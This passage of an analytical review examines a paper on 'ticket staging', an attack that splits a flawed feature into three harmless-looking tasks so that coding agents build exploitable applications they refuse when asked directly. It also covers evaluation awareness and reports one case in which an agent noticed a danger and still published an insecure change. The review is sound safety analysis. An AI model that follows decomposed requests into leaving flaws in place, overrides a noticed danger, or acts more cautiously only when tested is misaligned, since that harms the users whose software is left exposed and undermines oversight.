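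The GPT models refused less, so the case that their gaps are real depends on how much test error it would take to explain them. For the true direct rate to equal the measured staged rate, the test would have had to miss about three-quarters of GPT 5.3's vulnerable applications from direct requests, or 85% of GPT 5.4's, and none from staged requests. Errors that large seem unlikely, but smaller ones could easily shift the gaps by several points.

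### Why 95% is a best-of-four figure

Steinberg and Gal also report that 95% of the targets were exploitable under at least one of the four agents that received both forms of request. A target counts even if only one agent produced a vulnerable application, so the figure is a rate for four attempts, not an attacker's success rate with a single agent. As with the repeated attempts discussed earlier, having more chances to succeed raises the rate.

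The average staged rate of the four agents is 65%. GPT 5.3 alone accounts for 171 of the roughly 189 targets in the 95%, and the other three agents add only about 18 between them. If the agents had failed on unrelated targets, the combined figure would have been higher still:

1 − (0.141 × 0.382 × 0.412 × 0.467) ≈ 99%

Each of the four factors is the share of targets on which one agent's application resisted the attack. The actual figure is lower because the applications tended to resist on the same targets.

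An attacker's success rate against a company that uses one agent is that agent's rate, between 53% and 86% on these targets. The 95% rate would apply to an attacker who could send the same tasks to all four agents and use whichever result was vulnerable. It is more informative about the targets, because for nearly all of them at least one current agent could complete the three tasks and leave the flaw in place.

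The 95% for staged requests is the share of targets exploitable under at least one of the four agents, so comparing it with a single agent's direct rate would exaggerate the difference. The paper doesn't give the equivalent share for direct requests, but it can't exceed the sum of the four direct rates, 31.6%, which is still far below 95%.

### The conclusions Steinberg and Gal draw

Staged requests drew only two refusals across all runs, but many runs still ended with an application that resisted the exploit. Opus 4.6 produced such an application in 93 of its 199 staged runs, and even GPT 5.3 did so in 28. Some of these applications may simply have lacked part of the feature, but the results are consistent with a fair amount of secure coding, at a lower rate than the direct requests suggest. Steinberg and Gal's statement that "ticket staging silences both defense modes simultaneously" is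 therefore almost literally true of refusal but too strong for secure coding, which they call hardening.

The paper calls the difference between direct and staged requests a "compositional gap" and describes it as "structural", meaning that it comes from combining pieces that each look harmless. It supports this by arguing that two other explanations fail.

One possible explanation for the gap is context fragmentation. An agent that starts afresh with each task never sees the earlier conversation, so it might miss the flaw. To test this, the researchers repeated the staged test in a single continuous session. They estimate that this closed only about half of the gap, but the drops they report for the four matched agents amount to less than half.

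The researchers call the other explanation "pure safety-bypass", meaning that innocent wording alone would get a request past a model's defences and splitting it into tasks would add nothing. They reply that the direct requests were also worded as ordinary work, yet the Claude models mostly refused them and the GPT models mostly returned code that withstood the exploit. This argument holds only if the direct requests looked as innocent as the staged tasks.

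The paper's conclusion says that the gap "survives both alternative explanations", but its introduction says that "both alternatives contribute", in proportions that vary between providers, and its abstract rules out context fragmentation only as the sole explanation. The more cautious version in the introduction and abstract fits the evidence better, because lost context and innocent wording could together account for much of the gap even if neither accounts for all of it alone.

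## Did the agents refuse the direct request or write safer code?

The four agents' low rates of vulnerable code under direct requests could come from refusals, secure code, or code that doesn't do what was requested. Steinberg and Gal attribute the Claude models' low rates mainly to refusal and the GPT models' low rates mainly to hardening the code. They counted refusals but didn't measure hardening separately, so the evidence for their claim about the GPT models is much weaker.

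### Two gates

A direct request ends in a vulnerable application only if it passes two gates. The agent has to agree to write code, and the code then has to contain a flaw that the exploit test can use. If r is the refusal rate, the earlier formula becomes:

direct vulnerable rate = (1 − r) × vulnerable rate among answered requests

Dividing the direct rate by 1 − r therefore gives the share of the agent's answers that were vulnerable. The paper's text gives the two Claude refusal rates only as a range, 78% to 89%, and gives no rate for either GPT model. A 37% label in one of its charts apparently belongs to one of the GPT models.

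The total of 54 direct requests per agent suggested earlier also fits these refusal rates, since 42, 48 and 20 refusals out of 54 come to 78%, 89% and 37%. If there were 54, the direct results looked like this:

| Agent | Refused | Vulnerable | Answered but not exploited | Vulnerable share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42 or 48 | 0 | 12 or 6 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42 or 48 | 1 | 11 or 5 | 8% or 17% |
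| GPT 5.4, if it refused 37% | 20 | 5 | 29 | 15% |
| GPT 5.3, if it refused 37% | 20 | 11 | 23 | 32% |

If a GPT model refused nothing, its vulnerable share would equal its direct rate, which is about 9% for GPT 5.4 and 20% for GPT 5.3.

All of these shares are far below the staged rates. Opus 4.6, for example, produced vulnerable applications in 53% of its staged runs but in at most 17% of its direct answers. This is weak evidence that the Claude models also code more securely when they see the whole request at once, because there are only six or twelve direct answers per model, and they cover only the requests that the model did not refuse.

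### What the refusals hide

Opus 4.6 refused 78% to 89% of its requests, so its code is available for only the other 11% to 22%, which may not be typical. It may have answered the requests where the flaw was hardest to notice, and its answers would then contain more flaws than answers to the refused requests would have. Or it may have answered only when there was an obvious safe way to build the feature, which would make its coding look better than it is.

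The published figures do limit what the refused requests could have added. If every one of them would have led to secure code, the vulnerable rate would stay where it is. If every one would have led to a vulnerable application, the rate would rise by the full refusal rate. So:

measured direct rate ≤ rate if the agent had answered everything ≤ measured direct rate + r

| Agent | Lowest possible rate | Highest possible rate | Staged rate |
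|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 78% or 89% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.9% | 80% or 91% | 53.3% |
| GPT 5.4, if it refused 37% | 9.3% | 46% | 61.8% |
| GPT 5.3, if it refused 37% | 20.4% | 57% | 85.9% |

The staged rates of both Claude models are well within their limits. Without its refusals, Opus 4.6 might have written the flaw for 2% of the direct requests or for 53%, its rate under staging. So the direct results can't show whether staging changed how securely the Claude models code.

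The GPT model that refused 37% of direct requests could be either GPT 5.3 or GPT 5.4. Even if every request it refused would have produced a vulnerable application, its direct rate would still be below its staged rate, by about 29 points if it is GPT 5.3 or about 16 points if it is GPT 5.4. Something other than refusal must explain that remaining gap, provided that the exploit test labelled the answers correctly and that the targets tested directly were about as vulnerable under staging as the full set.

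### The same problem in clinical trials

Medical statisticians face a similar difficulty, which they call truncation by death, when they compare patients' quality of life after two treatments and some patients die before anyone can measure it. *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification* treats a dead patient's quality of life as undefined and rejects filling it in as if a questionnaire had been lost. *Causal Inference with Truncation-by-Death and Unmeasured Confounding* (2021) contrasts truncation by death with censoring, where an outcome exists but nobody recorded it. *Causal Inference* (2017) gives an example from economics, where researchers measure how job training affects hourly wages but some of the people trained are unemployed and have no wage.

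Zehavi and Nevo (2021), in *Matching methods for truncation by death problems*, discuss two simple ways of handling such data. The first compares only the survivors, but the difference between them isn't a causal effect. For instance, a drug that keeps very ill patients alive could look worse than an older drug under which they would have died, because their low scores now count. The second gives everyone who died a score of zero, which keeps all patients in the comparison but combines survival and quality of life in one number.

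The vulnerable rate combines the effects of refusal and secure coding, because each refusal counts as zero. It is useful to a company that only wants to know how often a request leaves a flaw in its software, but it is a poor measure of how well the agent codes.

A third approach, principal stratification, groups patients by whether they would survive under both treatments, only one, or neither. The treatment's effect on quality of life is well defined only for patients who would survive under both. Because each patient receives only one treatment, researchers can't observe who belongs to this group. They have to add assumptions or calculate upper and lower limits on the effect. *Causal Inference with Truncation-by-Death and Unmeasured Confounding* describes some of the published limits as often too wide to be very useful. *A unified framework for bounding causal effects on the always-survivor*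 (2024) derives limits for several groups but leaves out patients who would die under both treatments, because the data contain no valid information about them.

In a test of coding agents, answering the request corresponds to surviving. The agents refused almost no staged requests, so nearly every target falls into one of two groups, those where the agent answers both forms of the request and those where it answers only the staged one.

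Unlike doctors, testers can also give the same target both forms of request, which shows directly which group it belongs to. Suppose Opus 4.6 answered 12 direct requests and wrote one vulnerable application. If its staged runs on the same 12 targets produced seven vulnerable applications, then staging was associated with less secure code on those targets. If they also produced one, there would be no sign of a difference in coding, and the gap in overall rates could come entirely from refusal. Steinberg and Gal's run records should be enough for this comparison, but the overall rates are not.

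Such a comparison would need several runs of each target to assign it to a group reliably, because an agent may refuse a request on one attempt and answer it on the next. The group being compared could also be unusual, because the direct requests that Claude answers are probably the least suspicious ones. Its code for those may be a poor guide to what it would write for the others. Zehavi and Nevo note the same criticism of studies that focus on patients who would survive under both treatments.

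A model developer could better estimate what code a model would have written for the requests it refused by giving them to a version without the usual training to refuse. Anthropic included such a "helpful-only" version of Claude Sonnet 4.6 in its tests for dangerous capabilities. Code from a helpful-only version would still be indirect evidence about the released model, since the difference in training might also affect how securely the model codes.

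### Does a "secure" verdict show hardening?

For the GPT models, the main uncertainty is about the requests they answered. Steinberg and Gal write that on direct prompts the models "refuse or generate hardened code 80–100% of the time". Those figures are 100% minus the vulnerable rates, 20.4% and 0%, so every answered request that did not end in a successful exploit counts as hardening.

A "secure" verdict may also mean that the feature was missing or didn't work. Zhao reports that the best-performing agent on the SusVibes benchmark wrote functionally correct code for 57% of tasks, but code that was both correct and secure for only 11.8%. A test that counted everything except working, insecure code as secure could have given the same agent a score of 55%. In the same study, telling agents which weaknesses to watch for improved security by only about 3 percentage points and reduced the share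 of working solutions by up to 7. If a direct request alerts an agent to a flaw in a similar way, some of the extra "secure" verdicts may come from features that don't work.

The exploit may also miss a flaw because the agent built the feature differently. This is more likely under direct requests, because Steinberg and Gal checked each exploit against a solution built from the three staged tasks.

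Even when the code lacks the flaw, the agent may not have been responding to a security concern. In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, Ong and Vikati (2026) asked both products to build the same web application in two frameworks (ready-made foundations for such software), FastAPI and Next.js. They ran 25 tests of whether the agents had met the stated requirements. The agents passed 92% to 96% in FastAPI, but on average only 73% to 75% in Next.js. About half of the difference came from six tests where FastAPI's own components handle security. An agent may avoid a flaw by using a framework's standard component, which is no sign that it considered the request risky. That still counts as hardening under the definition used here, but it is weak evidence for a "defense mode" that direct requests switch on and staged ones switch off.

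Steinberg and Gal's audit sampled only "vulnerable" verdicts, so it can't settle whether the agents refused the direct request or wrote safer code. A better check would confirm that the feature works, adapt the exploit to the names and addresses the agent chose, and find the code that blocks the attack. Removing that code and running the exploit again would give stronger evidence, because if the attack then succeeded, the removed code had been blocking it.

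The work would be modest. The four agents received 54 direct requests each, or 216 in total. The three known refusal rates account for 110 refusals, and 17 runs were vulnerable. That leaves at most 89 cases to inspect, fewer than the 100 vulnerable cases the researchers have already checked by hand.

### Do the results rule out a "pure safety bypass"?

The low direct rates are what we would expect if innocent wording alone gets staged requests past a model's defences, an explanation called "pure safety bypass". Steinberg and Gal cite these rates as evidence against that explanation, but if staged requests succeed by avoiding the defences, a request that triggers them should usually fail. The direct requests clearly triggered a defence, since the Claude models refused at least 78% of them. Evidence against the explanation would have to come from a single, unstaged request that triggered no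 defence and still produced few vulnerable applications.

Wording alone can decide whether a model refuses. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 model two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material. The model fully answered one and flatly refused the other, which was worded slightly more suspiciously. Both were single prompts, so the difference didn't come from splitting a request into stages. This is one example from an older model, but it shows why a drop in compliance between two prompts doesn't by itself rule out an effect of wording.

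Steinberg and Gal's argument works only if the direct requests looked as innocent as the staged tasks. At least one apparently did not, since the agent that refused it wrote that the request "explicitly asks me to introduce a security vulnerability".

The GPT results do count against a narrower claim, that refusal is the only defence involved. If it were, answered direct requests should lead to vulnerable applications about as often as staged requests do. Multiplying each staged rate by the share of direct requests answered gives the direct rate that this claim predicts:

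| Agent | Refusal rate | Predicted direct rate | Measured direct rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 | 37%, if the label is for this model | 54% | 20.4% |
| GPT 5.4 | 37%, if the label is for this model | 39% | 9.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78% or 89% | 13% or 6.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% or 89% | 12% or 6% | 1.9% |

The measured rates are lower in every row. For the Claude models, the difference is only a few applications and could come from which requests they answered. The differences for the GPT models are much larger. Refusal alone would explain their direct rates only if GPT 5.3 had refused about 76% of the requests and GPT 5.4 about 85%. Refusal rates that high are hard to reconcile with Steinberg and Gal's description of these models as mostly hardening their code.

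Errors in the "secure" verdicts could still weaken this conclusion. Even if every request that the GPT model refused would have produced a vulnerable application, which is the assumption most favourable to the refusal-only claim, the claim would hold only if some of these verdicts were wrong. If the 37% belongs to GPT 5.3, about 15 of its 23 "secure" verdicts would have to be wrong, which seems unlikely. If it belongs to GPT 5.4, the number is about 8 of 29, which is conceivable if the agent often left out part of the feature. The refusal-only claim is probably false for the GPT models, but inspecting those verdicts would make the case much firmer.

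Rejecting the narrower account doesn't rule out the broader bypass account. An agent might respond to a suspicious request by writing more careful code, and innocent wording could avoid that response just as it avoids a refusal. Steinberg and Gal's conclusion that staging suppresses both defences at once is close to this account.

### Why might the Claude and GPT agents respond differently?

The difference in refusals between the two providers could come from how they trained their models. Yuan and colleagues describe safe-completion training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5. Earlier OpenAI models learned to decide from the prompt whether to comply or refuse. Safe-completion training instead focuses on the response and rewards the model for being as helpful as the safety rules allow.

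The training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from example responses, which may answer fully, offer only general and harmless help, or decline with an explanation and alternatives. In the second, called reinforcement learning, the model writes responses and other models score them. Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely. The score is a product:

reward = helpfulness × safety

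Both factors run from 0 to 1. In an invented example, an insecure version of a feature might score 1.0 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so its reward would be 0. A polite refusal might score 0.3 for helpfulness and 1.0 for safety, for a reward of 0.3. Building the feature without the flaw might score 0.8 and 1.0, for a reward of 0.8. The method could therefore favour safer code over refusal, but it still leaves room for refusals. Under OpenAI's policy, the model should decline when a user states a clear intent to cause harm, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

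To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that were meant to differ only in their safety training. On prompts with unclear intent, the safe-completion version gave safer responses than the version trained to refuse. On openly malicious prompts, the two were about equally safe, but the safe-completion version's safe responses scored over one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Human reviewers rated 90% of its responses as safe, compared with 87% for the other version. They found it more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%, with the rest tied.

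These results are good evidence that the method replaces some flat refusals with safe, partial help. They are only indirect evidence about coding agents, because the prompts came from ChatGPT, the graders judged written responses, and nobody attacked a running application. The paper also covers GPT-5 rather than GPT 5.3 or GPT 5.4 in Codex. The contrast with Anthropic is not clear-cut either, since Yuan and colleagues note that Anthropic had already reported preferring responses that were both helpful and within its policies when it trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

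If the GPT agents received such training, it might also help explain their high rates on staged requests. The scoring models described in the paper take a prompt and the final response to it as input. When a flaw emerges only from several pieces of work combined, each response may look harmless and earn a high safety score. No one has published a test of this explanation.

The harness instructions are another possible cause. Anthropic tested this and reported the results in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6. It ran 49 malicious prompts ten times each with the standard Claude Code tools, and the model refused 83.2% of the time. It then added the Claude Code instructions and a reminder, shown when the model reads a file, to consider whether the file is malicious. The refusal rate rose to 99.6%. For Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic reports a rise from 79.3% to 99.4% in the same test.

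With the added instructions and reminder, Opus 4.6 also helped with more of the legitimate or ambiguous requests in the test (95.6%, up from 91.8%), as did Sonnet 4.6 (91.8%, up from 88.5%), so the models did not simply refuse more of everything. Anthropic added the instructions and the reminder together, so the results don't show how much each contributed. Anthropic found a similar effect in chat with the later Claude Opus 5, which handled harmful requests better with claude.ai's safety instructions than without a system prompt.

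In Steinberg and Gal's paper, Opus 4.6 declined one direct request with the words "My instructions require me to avoid introducing security vulnerabilities", which suggests that the harness played a part. A model's account of its own behaviour isn't always accurate, though. Anthropic's prompts were also requests for things like malware and tools for attacking websites, and an instruction that raises refusals by 16 points on those prompts may have a larger or smaller effect on requests for flawed features.

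There is also little sign that the GPT agents write more secure code in general. In staged runs, where the agents almost never refused, the two GPT models produced more vulnerable applications than the two Claude models. On ordinary requests, Ong and Vikati found hardly any difference between Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4. In each of six sessions per product, they made six feature requests in sequence and ran eight tests for protections that the requests hadn't mentioned. Claude Code passed 20 of 48 tests and Codex passed 19. Both always passed the same three tests and always failed the same four, so their results differed only on the test for rejecting weak passwords. Eight tests on one type of application can't rule out a difference elsewhere, but they don't support the idea that Codex writes more secure code.

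Training and harness instructions alone can't explain the gap between staged and direct requests, because each agent had the same training and standing instructions for both. They may explain why one provider's agents refused direct requests while the other's more often wrote code. Steinberg and Gal's experiment can't separate the effects of training from those of harness instructions, because every Claude model ran in Claude Code and every GPT model ran in Codex. Ong and Vikati acknowledge the same limitation in their study.

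Separating the effects of the models from those of their harnesses would require running both providers' models in the same harness, with and without the same safety instructions. OpenCode, which Steinberg and Gal already used for the other five models, would be an obvious candidate. If Claude still refused most direct requests there and the GPT models still answered most of them, the models would be the more likely cause of the difference. If the difference shrank when the instructions matched, much of it probably came from the harnesses.

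## Is the gap due to splitting the task or to what the direct prompt reveals?

Steinberg and Gal attribute the gap between staged and direct requests mainly to splitting the work into harmless-looking tasks. But their direct prompts may also have revealed more about the flaw than the staged tasks did. If so, a single request that revealed equally little might have produced vulnerable code almost as often as the staged tasks.

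### What did the direct prompts reveal?

Each direct prompt described the full code change and the resulting behaviour in the style of an ordinary ticket. According to Steinberg and Gal, the prompt did not name a type of flaw or tell the agent to introduce one. Their example fragment specifies a database model and a web address, and doesn't mention security.

The refusals Steinberg and Gal quote give a different impression. The Opus 4.6 refusal mentioned earlier cites a request that "explicitly asks" for a vulnerability, another cites a request to "deliberately introduce" a flaw, and a third cites "a direct ask" for an information leak. Steinberg and Gal chose the refusals in their appendix for variety, so these may not be typical.

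The gap may exist because the direct prompts revealed the flaw. A prompt can do this without using security terms if it describes a finished application whose behaviour is plainly insecure. The reason given in one refusal was that the requested change would remove a filter protecting internal data, so that prompt may well have described the removal.

The other reading is that the agent inferred the flaw from seeing the whole change, then described the request as if the user had spelled it out. The quoted refusals fit this reading because they explain in some technical detail why the code would be unsafe. They don't prove it, though, because an agent could give the same explanation for a flaw that the prompt had pointed out.

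If the direct prompts disclosed the flaw, the experiment compared suspicious direct requests with innocent staged ones, and the gap is larger than the effect of splitting alone. If the agents inferred the flaw from seeing the whole change, splitting prevented them from doing so and explains much of the gap. The explanation may differ between prompts.

*When Harmful Intent Dissolves into Technical Detail* (Xu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents on requests from a set of about 2,200 that would enable malicious cyber activity but never state that purpose. Checking each step of the agent's work caught significantly more harmful cases than relying on the agent to refuse the prompt. Having the model first imagine its actions and their likely consequences achieved part of that improvement. Agents can apparently infer harm from technical detail, but they often fail to without extra prompting.

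That result slightly favours the view that the gap is due to what the direct prompt reveals. The Claude models refused at least 78% of the direct requests, which would be a surprisingly high rate if they had to identify every flaw themselves. But Xu and colleagues tested requests for malicious activity rather than flawed features, and a flaw may be easier to spot in a complete description of one feature.

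Reading the direct prompts would answer most of this question. Steinberg and Gal's list of released materials includes the staged tickets, exploit programs and reference solutions, but not the direct prompts. The released metadata may contain the descriptions they based those prompts on.

### How the paper's description changed

The introduction to the May version of the paper says the agent that completes three staged tasks without comment refuses "an equivalent single request". The September version calls the single request "explicit" instead. This describes the quoted refusal better, because an explicit request for a vulnerability is not equivalent to three tasks that never mention one.

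However, the September version does not apply the revision throughout. It still calls the direct prompt "covert" when discussing alternative explanations, and its conclusion still calls the direct prompts "equivalent". A prompt cannot both openly ask for a flaw and be covert, so at least one of these descriptions must be wrong for some of the prompts.

The introduction's opening example also mismatches two flaws. Its three staged tasks lead to a mass-assignment flaw, but the refusal printed beside them concerns an information leak. Steinberg and Gal say the two flaws are closely related, but a hurried reader could easily think the agent had refused the same change it had just built. Their appendix quotes a refusal of what appears to be the same mass-assignment target, which would have been a fairer example. The mismatch doesn't affect the reported rates, which compare direct and staged requests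 for the same targets.

Steinberg and Gal's own explanation of why staging works also depends partly on what the prompt reveals. They write that the agent sees only innocuous tickets, so "its content-based safety reflex has nothing to refuse". The same explanation would apply to a single innocuous request.

### Five differences between the two forms

The direct and staged requests differed in at least five ways.

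| Difference | Staged request | Direct request |
|---|---|---|
| Number of requests | Three | One |
| Disclosure | Each task describes one piece of the change | The prompt describes the full change and the resulting behaviour |
| Wording | Researchers screened the tasks for suspicious language | The paper reports no such screening |
| Sessions | A fresh session for each task | One session |
| Code already in place | Later tasks start from the earlier changes | The agent starts from the original application |

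What a request reveals is related to its wording but separate from it. A request can use neutral technical language to reveal a flaw, or alarming words that reveal nothing specific.

The screening probably made the wording of the direct and staged prompts less comparable. Steinberg and Gal kept a staged sequence only if none of its tasks openly referred to a vulnerability, and they rejected tasks containing comments that would give the flaw away. The five outside reviewers also rated only staged tasks. Few candidates can have been rejected for overt wording, since three other reasons account for about 90% of the rejections, so the candidates were probably written to look routine from the start. The direct prompts may also have been written that way, but no reported check confirms it.

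Existing code could matter because an agent may examine a user's request more critically than the material it finds in a project. *V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared tasks where the user's prompt contained the dangerous instruction with tasks where the danger was in files, command output or other project material. Ten of the eleven models caused harm more often when the danger was in the project material. The difference was especially large for the GPT models and Opus 4.6, but it had disappeared in the newer Opus 4.8.

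This makes it plausible that a flaw spread between the current request and existing code would escape notice more easily than one described in a prompt. However, the two sets of tasks in V³AST-Bench were not the same, so part of the difference in results may come from how hard the tasks were. The project material also contained planted traps, whereas an agent in a later staged session mostly encounters ordinary code from earlier sessions.

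### The missing comparison

To separate splitting from disclosure, researchers would need a single request that does not state the insecure end state. It would have to concern the same targets and give the same technical detail as the staged tasks. Steinberg and Gal did not test one, so two of the four possible combinations are empty:

| | Insecure end state not stated | Insecure end state stated |
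|---|---|---|
| **One request** | Not tested | 0% to 20.4% vulnerable |
| **Three requests** | 53.3% to 85.9% vulnerable | Not tested |

The right-hand column assumes that the direct prompts did state the insecure end state, at least in technical terms. The measured gap runs diagonally across the table, so it changes both things at once. A result for the top-left cell would divide it into two parts:

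staged rate − direct rate = (staged rate − missing rate) + (missing rate − direct rate)

For GPT 5.4, the staged rate is 61.8% and the direct rate is 9.3%, a gap of 52.5 points. The direct prompt states the end state and the staged requests don't, so separating the effect of splitting from the effect of stating the end state requires a third rate, for a single request that doesn't state it. That rate is missing. If it were 55%, splitting would account for 6.8 points of the gap and stating the end state for 45.7. If it were 15%, splitting would account for 46.8 points and stating the end state for 5.7. Both values are hypothetical, and the published results don't rule out either.

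Testing the bottom-right cell as well would show whether the effects of splitting and disclosure depend on each other. Disclosure might have a large effect on a single request but a small one on a staged sequence, for example if an agent in a fresh session pays attention only to the current task. The split between the two brackets would then depend on which untested cell the researchers filled.

The comparison would need a check that the new requests disclose no more than the staged tasks. Outside reviewers could rate both without knowing which condition each came from. Steinberg and Gal already used such ratings for 21 staged sequences, so the method would need only a small extension.

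The comparison may be impossible for some targets. A complete description of the feature might make the flaw obvious to any competent reader, even in neutral language. If the prompt left out the revealing part, the agent could meet the request with a secure version, so the target would no longer be the same. In such cases, describing the whole change at once is what reveals the flaw, and it would be reasonable to count that disclosure as part of the effect of splitting.

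The continuous-session test described earlier doesn't fill the gap in the table, because the agent still received three requests.

### How secure is the code from ordinary single requests?

Agents often write insecure code in response to single, ordinary feature requests. The evidence comes from SusVibes, a benchmark built from open-source projects where a programmer had written a vulnerable feature and someone later fixed it. The researchers removed each feature, asked an agent to write it again from a description of what it should do, and ran the project's own tests to see whether the feature worked and whether the vulnerability had returned.

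*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, ICML 2026) reports results for 186 tasks. SWE-agent running Claude 4 Sonnet wrote the most working code, but 79.3% of its working solutions were insecure. Across all twelve combinations of agent and model, the average share of secure solutions was below 10%.

On SusVibes, where tasks are not split, the best agent wrote working but insecure code in about 45% of all its attempts. Opus 4.6's vulnerable rate under staging was not much higher, at 53.3%. The matched tests did not include single requests that leave out what the direct prompt reveals. If such requests gave results similar to those on SusVibes, disclosure would explain most of the gap.

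But comparing different studies has the problems described earlier. Claude 4 Sonnet is older than any of the four agents in the matched comparison, and SusVibes uses features that human programmers had already got wrong, which may make it unusually hard. The results show that splitting is not necessary for high rates of insecure code, but we can't use them to estimate the missing rate for Steinberg and Gal's targets.

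Another SusVibes experiment provides evidence against the idea that the direct prompts made the GPT agents write safer code simply by drawing attention to a flaw. If that were the reason, warning an agent about a flaw should help too. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested two kinds of warning in the full paper, which has the same title but uses an earlier set of 200 tasks. In one, the agent chose likely weaknesses from a list before writing the code. In the other, the researchers named the actual type of weakness and told the agent to avoid it. The baseline already included a general reminder to pay attention to security.

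| Security guidance | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 61.0% | 10.5% | 17% |
| Agent chooses likely weaknesses | 52.5% | 9.5% | 18% |
| Researchers name the weakness | 56.0% | 10.5% | 19% |

Naming the weakness made some insecure solutions secure, but other solutions that had been secure stopped working, and the total stayed the same. The researchers suggest that the agent focused on security and neglected the feature. The small security gain in the final ICML figures is far too little to close the gap between working and secure code.

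This makes it harder to attribute the GPT agents' low direct rates to a simple warning. However, a category of weakness is much vaguer than a description of the finished application. The agents that chose the weaknesses themselves picked an average of 7.5 per task, and their choices included the right one for 74% of secure solutions, compared with 61% of working but insecure ones. Knowing exactly where the danger is may therefore help more than knowing a general category. The hint experiment also used only Claude 4 Sonnet, which may respond to warnings differently from GPT 5.3 or GPT 5.4.

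Newer models don't necessarily write much more secure code. Replacing Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3 Pro in the same agent raised the share of tasks completed from 19.5% to 38.0%, but the share completed with secure code rose only from 7.0% to 11.0%.

### Do suspicious words raise refusal rates?

Many prompts in common safety datasets contain overt cue words, and models refuse these prompts more often than requests with the same aim but no such words. A high refusal rate on these datasets can therefore overstate how well a model recognises harm in general. If the direct prompts contained similar cues, those cues could have inflated the Claude models' refusal rates.

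Words associated with attacks, such as "exploit" or "payload", can provoke refusals even when the request is legitimate. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 prompts from a competition in which student teams defend computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 30.5% of prompts containing such words and 11.2% of the others. The researchers describe the two groups as equivalent in meaning, but they apparently sorted the students' existing prompts by keyword. Part of the difference could therefore come from the tasks, since someone analysing malware is more likely to use these words than someone reading a log.

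A smaller test in the same study kept the tasks the same and changed only the wording. Students sometimes mentioned that they were authorised to do the work, for instance because they were on the defending team. The models refused 21.8% of these prompts, but only 13.7% after the researchers rewrote them without the mention of authorisation. So wording alone can change a refusal rate by several points, and wording meant to reassure can raise it.

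Keywords explain only a small part of the refusals, though. The reported rates imply that only about 5% of the prompts contained the listed words and that these prompts accounted for fewer than 40 of the 291 refusals. Campbell and colleagues also tried to predict refusals from features of the prompts. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, keywords and mentions of authorisation scored 0.57, while a numerical representation of the prompt's overall meaning scored 0.83. Refusal seems to have depended on how close a request was to harmful topics, whether or not it used particular words.

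A direct prompt could trigger a refusal without naming a flaw, as Steinberg and Gal say theirs did. Removing cue words from a direct prompt would not make it comparable with the staged tasks if its overall meaning still signalled danger. Campbell and colleagues tested chat models from 2024 and identified refusals by matching phrases, so their figures are a poor guide to the size of this effect in current coding agents.

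A model can also notice a danger and carry on. In one V³AST-Bench run, a user asked an agent running Kimi-K3 in the Codex harness to make customer-support files downloadable without a login. The model noted that this would expose sensitive data and considered pausing. It then cited the harness's instruction to work autonomously, made the change and published it. In another run with the same harness, the model stopped. Feng, Xiong and colleagues report these as individual cases, without a rate, but the cases show that a prompt that reveals the danger doesn't guarantee a safe result.

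### Could the agents have recognised a test?

An openly harmful request may look like part of a safety evaluation, because real attackers have good reason to hide their aims. If an agent is more cautious when a request looks like a test, its score on direct requests would overstate how safely it behaves in normal use. Staged tasks look more like routine work, or perhaps like a test of programming skill, and might not prompt the same caution. Part of the gap between staged and direct results would then reflect how artificial each kind of request looked.

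How often a model complies seems to depend on which kind of test its reasoning mentions. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examined the written reasoning of the model Qwen3-32B. The model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it wrote that someone was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it wrote that someone was testing its limits. Feng, Xiong and colleagues expect the same of coding agents, which might prioritize finishing the task in a test of skill and become overly cautious in a test of safety. They list this as a limitation of their benchmark and did not measure it.

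Such correlations don't show that recognising a test causes a refusal. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, tested for a causal link in the model QwQ-32B. They identified the 5,000 neurons, or internal units, whose activity changed most when the model wrote that it was probably being tested, and held them at their usual level. The model almost stopped mentioning tests and refused fewer harmful requests.

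However, the written remarks about tests explained only 4% to 10% of the drop in refusals. Refusals also fell in responses that would not have mentioned a test anyway. When the researchers preserved the part of the units' output linked to refusal, about half of the lost refusals came back, while remarks about tests stayed rare. Some of the same units evidently support both test recognition and refusal, so a model may suspect a test and refuse without one causing the other.

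A model can also distinguish tests from normal use without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six models and found that the internal activity of each differed between test questions and real conversations. At least 93.9% of each model's responses gave no sign that it suspected a test, and the internal activity did not reliably predict which responses would give one. None of the refusals that Steinberg and Gal quote mentions a test, but this is weak evidence that the agents didn't suspect one.

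These three studies used general questions and harmful requests, not requests for flawed software, and there is less evidence on coding. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to add type hints more often in code that seemed to be for a test. Type hints are harmless notes about the kind of data a program handles. The models still added them more often in such code after the researchers suppressed every detected remark about being tested. This shows that a coding model can act on signs of a test without mentioning them, but the researchers had trained these models to respond to those signs.

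The UK AI Security Institute studied models working as coding assistants inside an AI company. Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 could both tell test scenarios from real use when asked. The institute was looking for sabotage of safety research, so its findings don't show whether recognizing a test affects refusals of insecure features.

The matched comparison tested direct and staged requests on the same applications, taken by Steinberg and Gal from a public benchmark of programming skill. An agent might recognise the applications under either form of request, so recognition alone can't explain the gap. It could still contribute if a familiar benchmark application combined with a suspicious request looked especially like a safety test. Researchers could check by running the same direct requests on unfamiliar, realistic applications and seeing whether refusal rates change.

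## How much of the gap comes from lost context or from working in several turns?

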